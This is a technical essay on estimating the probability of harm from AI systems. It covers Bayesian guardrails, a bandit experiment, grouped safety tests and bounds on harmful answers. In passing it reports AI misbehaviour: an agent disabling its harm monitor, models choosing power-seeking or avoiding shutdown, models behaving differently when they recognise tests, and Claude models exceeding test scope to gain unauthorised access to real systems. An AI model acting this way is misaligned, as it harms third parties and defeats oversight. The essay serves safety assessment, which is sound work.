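A guardrail ranks theories by harm probability to find a credible bound, but by posterior probability to find the plausible set. It keeps a theory in the plausible set if the theory's posterior probability is at least α times the running total, including that theory. The set doesn't have to cover any particular share of the posterior. With 1,000 equally plausible theories and α = 0.05, it contains only 20 of them, because the 21st has less than a twentieth of the running total.

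The maximum therefore depends on how finely the designer divides up the theories. Suppose theory 3 is split into ten variants that differ in some irrelevant detail, each with a posterior of 0.003. The predictive probability and all the credible bounds stay the same. But at α = 0.01 none of the variants qualifies, so the maximum drops from 0.5 to 0.001 and the action goes ahead. The theorem still holds, because each variant also has a tenth of the prior weight and α would have to be ten times smaller. Choosing α therefore requires knowing how the list of theories divides up the truth.

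*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which presents an earlier design for a cautious agent, defines the set differently. The agent adds world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until the set holds more than a share β of its posterior. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. The highest harm probability in such a set is never below the credible bound at level β, because theories holding more than β of the posterior have harm probabilities at or below that maximum. With β = 0.95, the set in the example contains theories 1 and 2, so a guardrail that used the set's highest harm probability would accept the action.

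A credible bound also applies to only one action at a time. Suppose there are 25 equally likely theories and 25 actions, and under each theory a different action is certain to do harm. Each action is harmless with 96% probability, so its 95% bound is zero, but an agent that takes all 25 is certain to do harm. The predictive probability for each action is 0.04, well over the threshold, and the plausible maximum is 1 for any α up to 0.04, so both of these would block every action.

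### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a version of the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms has ten features that the agent can see, and each feature is on or off. A hidden list of ten ones and zeros determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has on, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

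If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which the paper counts as a death. The limit is the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many random set-ups. An arm whose mean reward equals the limit therefore explodes half the time, and one whose mean is two points lower explodes about 2% of the time. The agent prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards, so its goal conflicts directly with safety. The paper compares this to a company whose pursuit of profit conflicts with safety.

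The agent has 1,024 theories, one for each possible hidden list, and initially gives them equal probability. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, or until the guardrail rejects every arm. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes, for several rejection thresholds.

| Guardrail | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|
| True harm probability, which a real guardrail could not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
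| Predictive probability | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| Largest-product rule | Cautious, much like the plausible maximum with a small α |
| Plausible maximum, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at high thresholds, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Plausible maximum, middling α | Similar to the predictive probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
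| Plausible maximum, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, because it rarely rejects an arm |

Raising α increased the agent's reward up to a point. At a threshold of 0.1 and a high α, the reward started to fall because so many episodes ended early.

The deaths at a threshold of 0.1 are unsurprising, even for the guardrail that uses the true harm probabilities. If every action carried a 10% risk of death, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. Limiting the risk of death over a whole episode to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.0004.

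A second test checked how often the plausible maximum was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms at random, with no rejections and no deaths. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger α, the actual success rate was far higher than this bound. But the good overall rate came from the safer arms, and for arms that exploded half the time, the maximum at large α was usually too low.

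A guardrail is meant to catch dangerous actions, so its overall success rate is a poor measure of its quality. The failure is partly due to how the set is defined. Before any evidence arrives, all 1,024 lists are equally plausible, but a guardrail with α = 0.05 uses only 20 of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break.

The experiment also favours the predictive probability. The program draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so predicted risks are correct on average. For example, about 4% of the actions with a predicted risk of 4% explode. The plausible maximum should help most when the prior gives the true theory too little weight, which the experiment doesn't test.

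### Choosing α and the threshold

Suppose a developer can test the action from the three-theory example in a sandbox, where a harmful outcome would not hurt anyone. If theory 3 is true, each trial independently has a 50% chance of harm. The table shows the figures after a run of harmless trials.

| Harmless trials | Posterior of theory 3 | Predictive probability | Maximum, α = 0.01 | Maximum, α = 0.0014 |
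|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.0077 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 0.0039 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.005, the predictive probability and the maximum at α = 0.01 both allow the action after two harmless trials. If theory 3 is true, there is a 25% chance that the first two trials are both harmless. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees at most about 67% confidence when α = 0.01 and the true theory has a prior weight of 0.03. A 95% guarantee needs α below 0.0015, as in the last column. The developer then needs five harmless trials, which has only about a 3% chance of happening if theory 3 is true.

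The predictive probability already accounts for the chance of a lucky run, so if a developer trusts the 3%, three more trials are worth running only if they take little time or money. A developer who suspects that 3% is too low can use the extra trials to guard against underestimating the risk.

The maximum can also be far too cautious, because a theory's posterior stops mattering once the theory is in the set. If theory 3 gave a harm probability of 0.006 instead of 0.5, the predictive probability would be 0.00025, a twentieth of the threshold, but the maximum at α = 0.01 would still block the action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since simple theories that fit any amount of data may still predict harm from harmless actions. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which a less pessimistic agent outperformed one that always assumed the worst.

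The maximum is most useful when no evidence can distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory correctly describes when harm occurs, and another describes when a monitoring system records harm. While the monitor works, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. The agent then proposes to disable the monitor, which is harmful under the first theory and harmless under the second. If the first theory has a weight of only 0.001, the predictive probability is 0.001 and the 95% bound is zero, so a guardrail using either number allows the action. The maximum at α = 0.0005 is 1, so a guardrail using it blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that a small enough α could prevent an agent's first act of tampering with its monitor.

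The predictive probability has a guarantee of its own, which follows from the same floor on the true theory's posterior. One of the terms in the predictive probability is w* × h*, and none of the others is negative. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

h* ≤ (predictive probability) / (δ × prior weight of the true theory)

With a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the true risk is at most 200 times the predictive probability. To be 95% sure of keeping the true risk below 0.005, a guardrail would have to block every action with a predictive probability above 0.000025. This threshold is very strict, but the guardrail doesn't have to search for the worst plausible theory.

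Neither kind of guarantee limits the risk of a long series of actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry an independent risk just under 0.005, harm is more than 99% likely. A guardrail that uses the predictive probability can limit the total risk by adding up the probabilities for the actions it accepts and stopping before the sum exceeds 0.01. The chance of any harm is then at most 1%, even if the harms are correlated. This assumes that the guardrail's posterior is sound and that the guardrail updates it after each action. Adding up 95% bounds doesn't limit the risk in this way, since the bounds for the 25 actions above add up to zero.

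### If no theory is true

Everything so far assumes that the true theory is on the guardrail's list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, accepts the proofs but argues that nobody can check this assumption. Checking it would require showing that the system's theories include one that models the world accurately enough to predict harm. For a system that people use in every area of life, showing this is the same safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The note adds that if the assumption fails, the bound gives no information about the true risk, and no weaker guarantee applies.

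Bengio and colleagues point out that when the data are independent and no theory is true, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the data. Their own counterexample shows that this fallback can help little.

Suppose an action does harm half the time, but the guardrail considers only two theories, a harm rate of 10% and a harm rate of 90%, with equal prior weight. Each harmful trial multiplies the odds on the 90% theory by nine, and each harmless one divides them by nine. Once harmless trials are ahead by three, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the 10% theory, so with α = 0.01 the guardrail drops the 90% theory and reports a 10% risk. Late in a long series of trials, harmless ones are at least three ahead nearly half the time. At those moments the predictive probability and the 95% bound are also about 10%, so the criticism applies to every number that a guardrail computes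 from its posterior.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to a reply. It keeps the assumption and defends it. Its theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so they can express every known scientific model. The prior gives every theory some weight, with exponentially less for longer ones.

This makes it more plausible that the true theory has a positive prior weight, but the theorem also needs α to be smaller than δ times that weight. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight. A theory of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, then has a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and a 95% guarantee would need α to be about twenty times smaller than that. With α that small, almost any theory that the data had not clearly contradicted would count as plausible, so the guardrail would probably block nearly every action.

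Developers could apply the theorem starting at deployment, using the posterior at that point as the new prior. After a lot of training data, the true theory might have much more weight than it did in the original prior. But developers would still have to choose α without knowing which theory is true or how much weight it has.

According to the note, researchers could close the mathematical gaps, for instance by extending the theorems to uncountably many theories or to lists that contain only approximately correct ones. The note expresses more doubt about a related promise, that a system which only makes predictions will not pursue goals. Other people can build an agent around such a system, and no theorem about the system's training can prevent that.

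### Estimates and loopholes

In the bandit experiment, the computer could calculate the posterior exactly because there were only 1,024 theories. A guardrail for a general-purpose AI system would need a neural network to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, because the guardrail has to search for a cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. They suggest training networks to do this search quickly and replacing complete theories with partial ones, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

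The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds a safety margin for estimation error. If the estimate is within 0.001 of the exact posterior probability, a guardrail with a limit of 0.005 should block any action whose estimate is above 0.004. The method fails when the possible error is as large as the limit. For example, a guardrail with a limit of 0.0001 and a possible error of 0.001 could never safely accept an action.

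The paper's accuracy argument also covers most but not all queries, and an agent that looks for actions the guardrail will accept may find the exceptions. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful action in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 10,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Its chance is better if it learns from the rejections. Bengio lists this as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research plan for a "Scientist AI" that predicts but does not act, calls for the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI system it checks. This makes loopholes harder to find, but every advance in agents then requires a matching advance in guardrails.

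### From the worst case back to the mean

The 2025 plan describes its guardrail in two ways. In the short term, the guardrail would use an adapted version of an existing AI model to estimate "probabilistic bounds over worst-case scenarios". Elsewhere in the plan, the guardrail withholds an answer when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

The 2026 paper from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, takes the second approach. The guardrail estimates the predictive probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

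Comparing the two cases is sensible, because a guardrail shouldn't block an answer for a harm that would happen anyway. But log-odds measure relative increases. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 1% to 1.5% adds only 0.4. The second answer adds about 5,000 times as much risk, yet a limit of 1 would block only the first. The paper sets a floor on probabilities before it takes log-odds, and a floor of one in a million would remove the first increase, so the choice of floor matters as much as the limit in determining which answers the guardrail blocks.

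The paper also sets a separate limit for a whole deployment. If the deployment has a finite length, developers could divide this limit among the answers, using either a fixed allowance per answer or a running risk budget. They would first have to establish how the risks of single answers combine, which the paper leaves to whoever builds a concrete system.

Its main theorem is about training rather than any single decision. To be dangerous in the paper's sense, a predictor must underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The theorem shows that the chance of training producing such a predictor is at most the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and the most that training could multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small but acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly.

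In one example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because the share can be much larger when errors are correlated. If one predictor in 1,000 misses this whole type of harm, the share is at least one in 1,000.

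The theorem measures danger by the posterior rather than by the true harm probability, which the 2024 bounds were meant to cap. If the data don't reveal a hazard, an honest predictor will underestimate it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. A guardrail that accepts the action in the three-theory example because it honestly underestimates theory 3 would be making one of these honest mistakes. The safety case does not yet support the claim, made by LawZero's senior director of research and development in the same announcement, that the Scientist AI is "the ideal solution" for guarding frontier AI systems.

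In the bandit experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every arm. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that can instead hand the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is more likely to do this when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. They also prove that, for events of limited complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause one that has not happened before.

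*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its agent returns control to a trusted mentor when uncertainty about the world makes further optimisation risky, and it will not trigger any simple event before a mentor has. This could prevent unfamiliar disasters without anyone having to list them in advance, but it gives no protection against a disaster that a mentor has already caused. Researchers have not yet found a version that a real computer could run.

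## Reading safety tests of language models

If a developer puts 5,000 prompts to a language model and finds no harm in any of the answers, the predictive probability of harm on the next prompt could be 0.02%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.06%. If the prompts were very alike, it could instead be 2%, with a bound of 6%. All four figures assume that the test resembled real use, which is hard to check because customers' prompts change and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

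### Five thousand prompts on fifty topics

If the 5,000 prompts are independent, a uniform prior gives a predictive probability of 1/5,002, or about 0.02%, and a 95% bound of 0.06%. But people who write safety tests tend to write prompts in groups. Suppose there are 100 prompts on each of 50 topics, and the answers on any one topic are either all harmless or all harmful. As with the device tested in 100 settings, the test then amounts to 50 trials, one per topic. The predictive probability rises to 1.9% and the bound to 5.7%.

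Most models probably lie between these extremes. Suppose an unknown share of topics is bad, and on a bad topic a fixed fraction of the answers do harm. With a uniform prior on the share of bad topics, the same clean test gives:

| Harmful answers on a bad topic | Predictive probability | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.10% | 0.29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.020% | 0.058% |

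In the middle row, 100 prompts would expose a bad topic 99.4% of the time, so the test still provides about as much evidence as 50 independent trials, but an untested bad topic causes less harm. In the last row, 100 prompts would miss a bad topic nine times out of ten, and the results are close to those for independent prompts. Grouping therefore matters most for concentrated faults, such as a subject on which the model never learned to refuse.

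A clean result is also evidence about the grouping. With a uniform prior on the harm rate, the chance of seeing no harm is 1/51 if each topic is all or nothing, but only 1/5,001 if the prompts are independent. A clean test therefore favours the all-or-nothing model by 98 to 1. An assessor who was 99% sure of independence before the test would now give the two models roughly even odds, with a predictive probability of harm of about 1% and a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of 4.4%. Salako and Zhao found a similar effect in software tests.

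The easiest remedy is to spread the same number of prompts over more topics. With ten prompts on each of 500 topics, the all-or-nothing figures fall to 0.2% and 0.6%.

### Related tasks and expected use

An assessor can also model the grouping directly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present a method called HIP-LLM that divides a model's tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains. Every subdomain has its own failure rate, and the rates within a domain come from a shared beta distribution with mean m and strength s. If m and s were known, a subdomain with k failures in n tests would have a posterior mean of

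(m × s + k) / (s + n)

The strength s has the same effect as s earlier tests. With m = 2% and s = 100, a subdomain that has passed ten tests gets an estimate of 1.8%, based mostly on neighbouring subdomains, while one that has passed 10,000 gets 0.02%, based mostly on its own results. Because m and s are unknown in practice, the method infers them from all the subdomains in the domain. It treats separate domains as independent, so failures in coding do not change the estimate for law.

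If each of the 50 topics is a subdomain, changing s can produce both extremes of the earlier example. When s is very large, all the topics share one rate, and the 5,000 prompts count as separate trials. As s approaches zero, each topic's rate approaches either 0 or 1, so the prompts count as only 50 trials.

HIP-LLM then weights the subdomains by how often customers are likely to use them, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum of the subdomain rates. The assessor states the prior for m and s as ranges rather than exact values, and the method computes a posterior for many combinations within those ranges. The result is an envelope around these posteriors, which gives one range for the predictive probability and another for the 95% bound. This resembles conservative Bayesian inference, but HIP-LLM searches only one family of priors,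 and the least favourable prior may lie outside it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of coding problems and two sets of reading questions, measuring wrong answers rather than harm. The expected chance of a correct answer to the next task was between about 80% and 87%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest. For all four models, the chance of a run without errors fell quickly as the run got longer.

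The weights can greatly change a model's error rate. Going by raw scores, raising the share of one reading benchmark, RACE-H, from 10% to 90% of reading tasks would raise Sonnet's error rate from 11% to 15% and GPT-4o's from 13% to 41%. The GPT-4o result is doubtful because the model ranks last on RACE-H in the paper's table of scores but second best in the paper's posterior curves.

In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 tasks, HIP-LLM's medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had the correct weights. A simple beta-binomial model with uniform priors gave 57.8%, so HIP-LLM's extra structure shows the effect of the prior but does not clearly improve accuracy. The results for 19,000 tasks contain an error, because two of the median ranges lie entirely outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible.

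HIP-LLM assumes that outcomes are independent once the failure rates are fixed. This suits tests that start a new chat for each task, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude long conversations and agents that carry memory between steps. They did examine 300 questions in a single session, but represented the resulting dependence as a rise in the success rate from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. This shifts the estimate but doesn't reduce the number of independent trials, whereas the increase from 0.02% to 2% came from reducing that number.

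### One prompt, many answers

A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it may refuse a request on one occasion and comply on the next. Write p(x) for the probability that it answers prompt x harmfully, and P(x) for the share of use that consists of that prompt. Then

θ = Σ P(x) × p(x)

For a given model, with fixed settings and a fixed definition of harm, p(x) describes only the randomness in the model's sampling. An assessor who doesn't know p(x) could in principle compute it, but couldn't learn which prompts customers will send by any amount of computing on the model.

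Two models can have the same θ of one in 1,000 in different ways. An erratic model has a one in 1,000 chance of answering any given prompt harmfully. A consistent model always answers the same 0.1% of prompts harmfully and never the others. A test that takes one answer per prompt can't distinguish them. But a user who generates 1,000 answers to a random prompt has a 63% chance of getting a harmful one from the erratic model, and a 0.1% chance from the consistent model.

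Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound p(x), the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt x, in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. The standard method is to sample n answers and compute a classical confidence interval. If none is harmful, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n, rather than 3/n, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side. The lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, which takes a million answers on average if p(x) is one in a million.

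Their alternative searches for harmful answers instead of waiting for them. All possible answers form a tree. Each branch adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the model assigns it a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability that an answer begins that way. Once a partial answer is harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful too. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far can't exceed p(x), so it is a guaranteed lower bound and needs no confidence level.

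The method decides where to search by comparing the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. It then expands the branches that are both probable and similar to the harmful examples. If this comparison guides the search poorly, the bound is weaker but still correct.

Each method could use 1,000 tokens per prompt. The table shows the best lower bound from the search over several sampling settings, and the range of upper bounds from plain sampling. Plain sampling's lower bound was always zero.

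| Request | Model | Lower bound, search | Upper bound, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive ingredients, for an authorised user | Phi-4 | 0.00000000000003 | 25–28% |
| Explosive ingredients, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0000006 | 4–5% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00000004 | 9% |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0000013 | 9–12% |

The 1,000-token budget favors the search over sampling, because it allows only about a dozen sampled answers from Phi-4. A million sampled answers, all harmless, would have brought the upper bound below 0.000004. Even so, if the probability of a harmful reply to the bomb request were exactly the search's lower bound, sampling would need about 1.7 million answers on average to find one.

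The search can prove that harm is possible but not that it is rare. For the bomb request, the true probability could be anywhere from the lower bound to about 5%, which is roughly 80,000 times higher. The lower bound is more useful at scale. If users sent that request a million times, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be at least 44%. In three of the four tests, though, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any one of three listed terms, so some of those answers may have been harmless.

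### A guarantee on average

Some statistical guarantees sound like upper bounds on the harm rate but promise less. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, study how often a language model fails to produce any acceptable answer to a question in a fixed number of attempts. Their first result applies equally to harm. If a test of N prompts has k failures, and the next prompt is exchangeable with the tested ones, then

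P(failure on the next prompt) ≤ average of (k + 1) / (N + 1)

In the proof, the next prompt is as likely to fail as any of the N tested prompts, so its chance of failure equals the expected share of failures among all N + 1. The developer has counted k failures among the tested prompts and assumes the worst case, that the next prompt also fails.

When none of 5,000 test prompts leads to harm, the formula gives 1/5,001, almost the same as the predictive probability from a uniform prior, and it needs no prior. But its value is guaranteed to be at least the true rate only on average, over all the test sets the developer might have drawn. If the true rate is 1%, the formula gives 1.02% on average, yet its value from a single test falls below the true rate nearly half the time. A 95% upper confidence bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of tests.

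Hu and colleagues checked the guarantee by splitting their data at random 500 times. For one Llama model with five attempts per trivia question, the failure rate was 17.79% and the average bound was 17.82%. They report that their bounds were tighter than classical confidence bounds for all eight models they tried. But their bounds have to hold only on average, while a confidence bound has to hold in nearly every test, so the two are not directly comparable.

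The difference matters when a regulator looks only at models that passed. Every model with a clean test gets the same figure, 0.0002, including the models with a true rate of 0.0005 that pass by luck, as 8% of them do. A guarantee that holds on average over all test results does not cover the clean results alone. The Bayesian predictive probability is conditional on the observed result, but its accuracy depends on its prior.

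The result also applies to grouped prompts. If the 50 topics are a random sample of the topics that customers bring, the developer can apply the formula to topics instead of prompts. If no topic produces harm, the formula gives 1/51, or about 2%, no matter how similar the prompts within a topic are.

### Forecasting rare harm from a small test

Counting harmful answers throws away information, because some prompts may have been much more likely than others to produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt instead of recording a single answer. It then fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extrapolates it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

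The curve is based on the assumption that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, with ten times as many prompts. Reducing it by another third for each further tenfold increase gives a probability of 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 0.017 for 100,000 and 0.065 for a million. A developer could predict a serious failure this way even if no answer in the test did harm.

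The paper tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and compared it with a simpler method that fits a lognormal-type curve to all the prompts. The typical errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen harm probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
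| Chance of any harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 50-fold average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. These misses mainly involve very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was under 0.02. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which is an advantage when underestimating is the dangerous mistake.

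The paper also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no tested prompt had made such a choice more likely than not, the forecasts of how many prompts would do so in deployment were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with about 13,000 for the simpler method. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does with real tools.

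Deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a million-fold extrapolation, and in the paper's red-teaming experiments the forecasts became more biased the further they extrapolated. The curve can also extrapolate only from weaknesses that the test already shows faintly. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers an unrelated fault, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably show no sign of it.

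Each forecast is a single number without an uncertainty range, so it is neither a predictive probability nor a credible bound. To get either, an assessor would have to add a probability distribution for the forecast's error, including the occasional error by a factor of thousands.

### A risk assessment without numbers

For the most serious risks, developers may have no harms to count and no curve to extrapolate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses words to express how likely its claims are about misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend. It calls severe misalignment that is unknown and present in all contexts "very unlikely", and the resulting catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

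One reader might take these phrases to mean 2% and 75%, which leaves a 0.5% chance of misalignment without mitigation. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%, nine times as much.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions.

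The two judgements are compatible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is and no chance otherwise. The predictive probability is then 0.5% and the 95% bound is 5%. If the chance of misalignment is 4% instead, the predictive probability is 0.2% and the 95% bound is zero. METR's words fit both cases, so nobody can convert them into either number. "Best guess" could also refer to the median, which is zero in both cases.

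The reasons for a verdict can be more informative than its wording. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Assessors have to redo any estimate that relies on limited capabilities each time they assess a more capable model. The value of a clean result also depends on how often the assessment would detect a problem. If it would detect severe misalignment only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers a 10% probability of it to about 7%.

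Anthropic's report supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which it rates as supporting only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger claim is reasonable if they could fail for separate reasons. Combining them adds less support if one mistake, such as misjudging how often models recognise tests, could undermine all four, just as four prompts on one topic provide less evidence than four on separate topics.

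### When real use differs from the test

The predictive probability and the bound apply to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose the 5,000 independent prompts gave a predictive probability of 0.0002, and 5% of customers' prompts later concern subjects the test left out. If the assessor expects harm on 2% of those, the overall probability rises to 0.0012, six times the original. Testing another 5,000 prompts on the old subjects would barely reduce the overall probability.

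A test can also overstate the risk of ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Treating the runs as independent trials with a uniform prior gives a predictive probability of 22% and a 95% credible upper bound of 33%. These figures apply to another run under the same conditions, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and not to ordinary use.

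Counting harms in many more records doesn't solve this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three but missed a batch that contained the fourth. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as severe.

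Four cases in 481 million is about eight per billion, but that is not a useful harm rate because all four came from tests built by one partner, where the rate was far higher. In those tests, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The missed batch also shows why a search that finds no harms needs to be tested for how many it misses. If a search catches only half of all harms, 5,000 apparently harmless answers provide about as much evidence as 2,500 answers known to be harmless, and the predictive harm probability and the credible upper bound both roughly double.

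It is harder to allow for models recognising that they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have known they were being evaluated. Improvements from training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not.

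Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model does harm on 1% of prompts in real use but never in a test it recognises. Otherwise, the model does harm on one in 100,000 prompts, both in tests and in real use. The table shows the assessor's estimates after 5,000 test prompts with no harm, with rates per million uses.

| Tests the model would recognise | Chance of the hidden problem | Predictive probability | 95% bound | 99% bound |
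|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost zero | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.014% | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.3% | 140 | 10 | 10,000 |
| All | 2.1% | 220 | 10 | 10,000 |

The 95% bound again gives no warning of the hidden problem. The predictive probability rises 22-fold from the first row to the last, but only because the assessor thought of the problem and gave it some probability. If the model recognises every test, running more tests can't lower the 2%.

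A few hundred prompts that the model can't distinguish from real use are enough to make the problem very unlikely, as the second row shows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building tests from past customer queries or small trial releases, and continuing to measure harm probabilities after release. Past queries make a test more realistic, but they don't cover new kinds of requests that customers make later.
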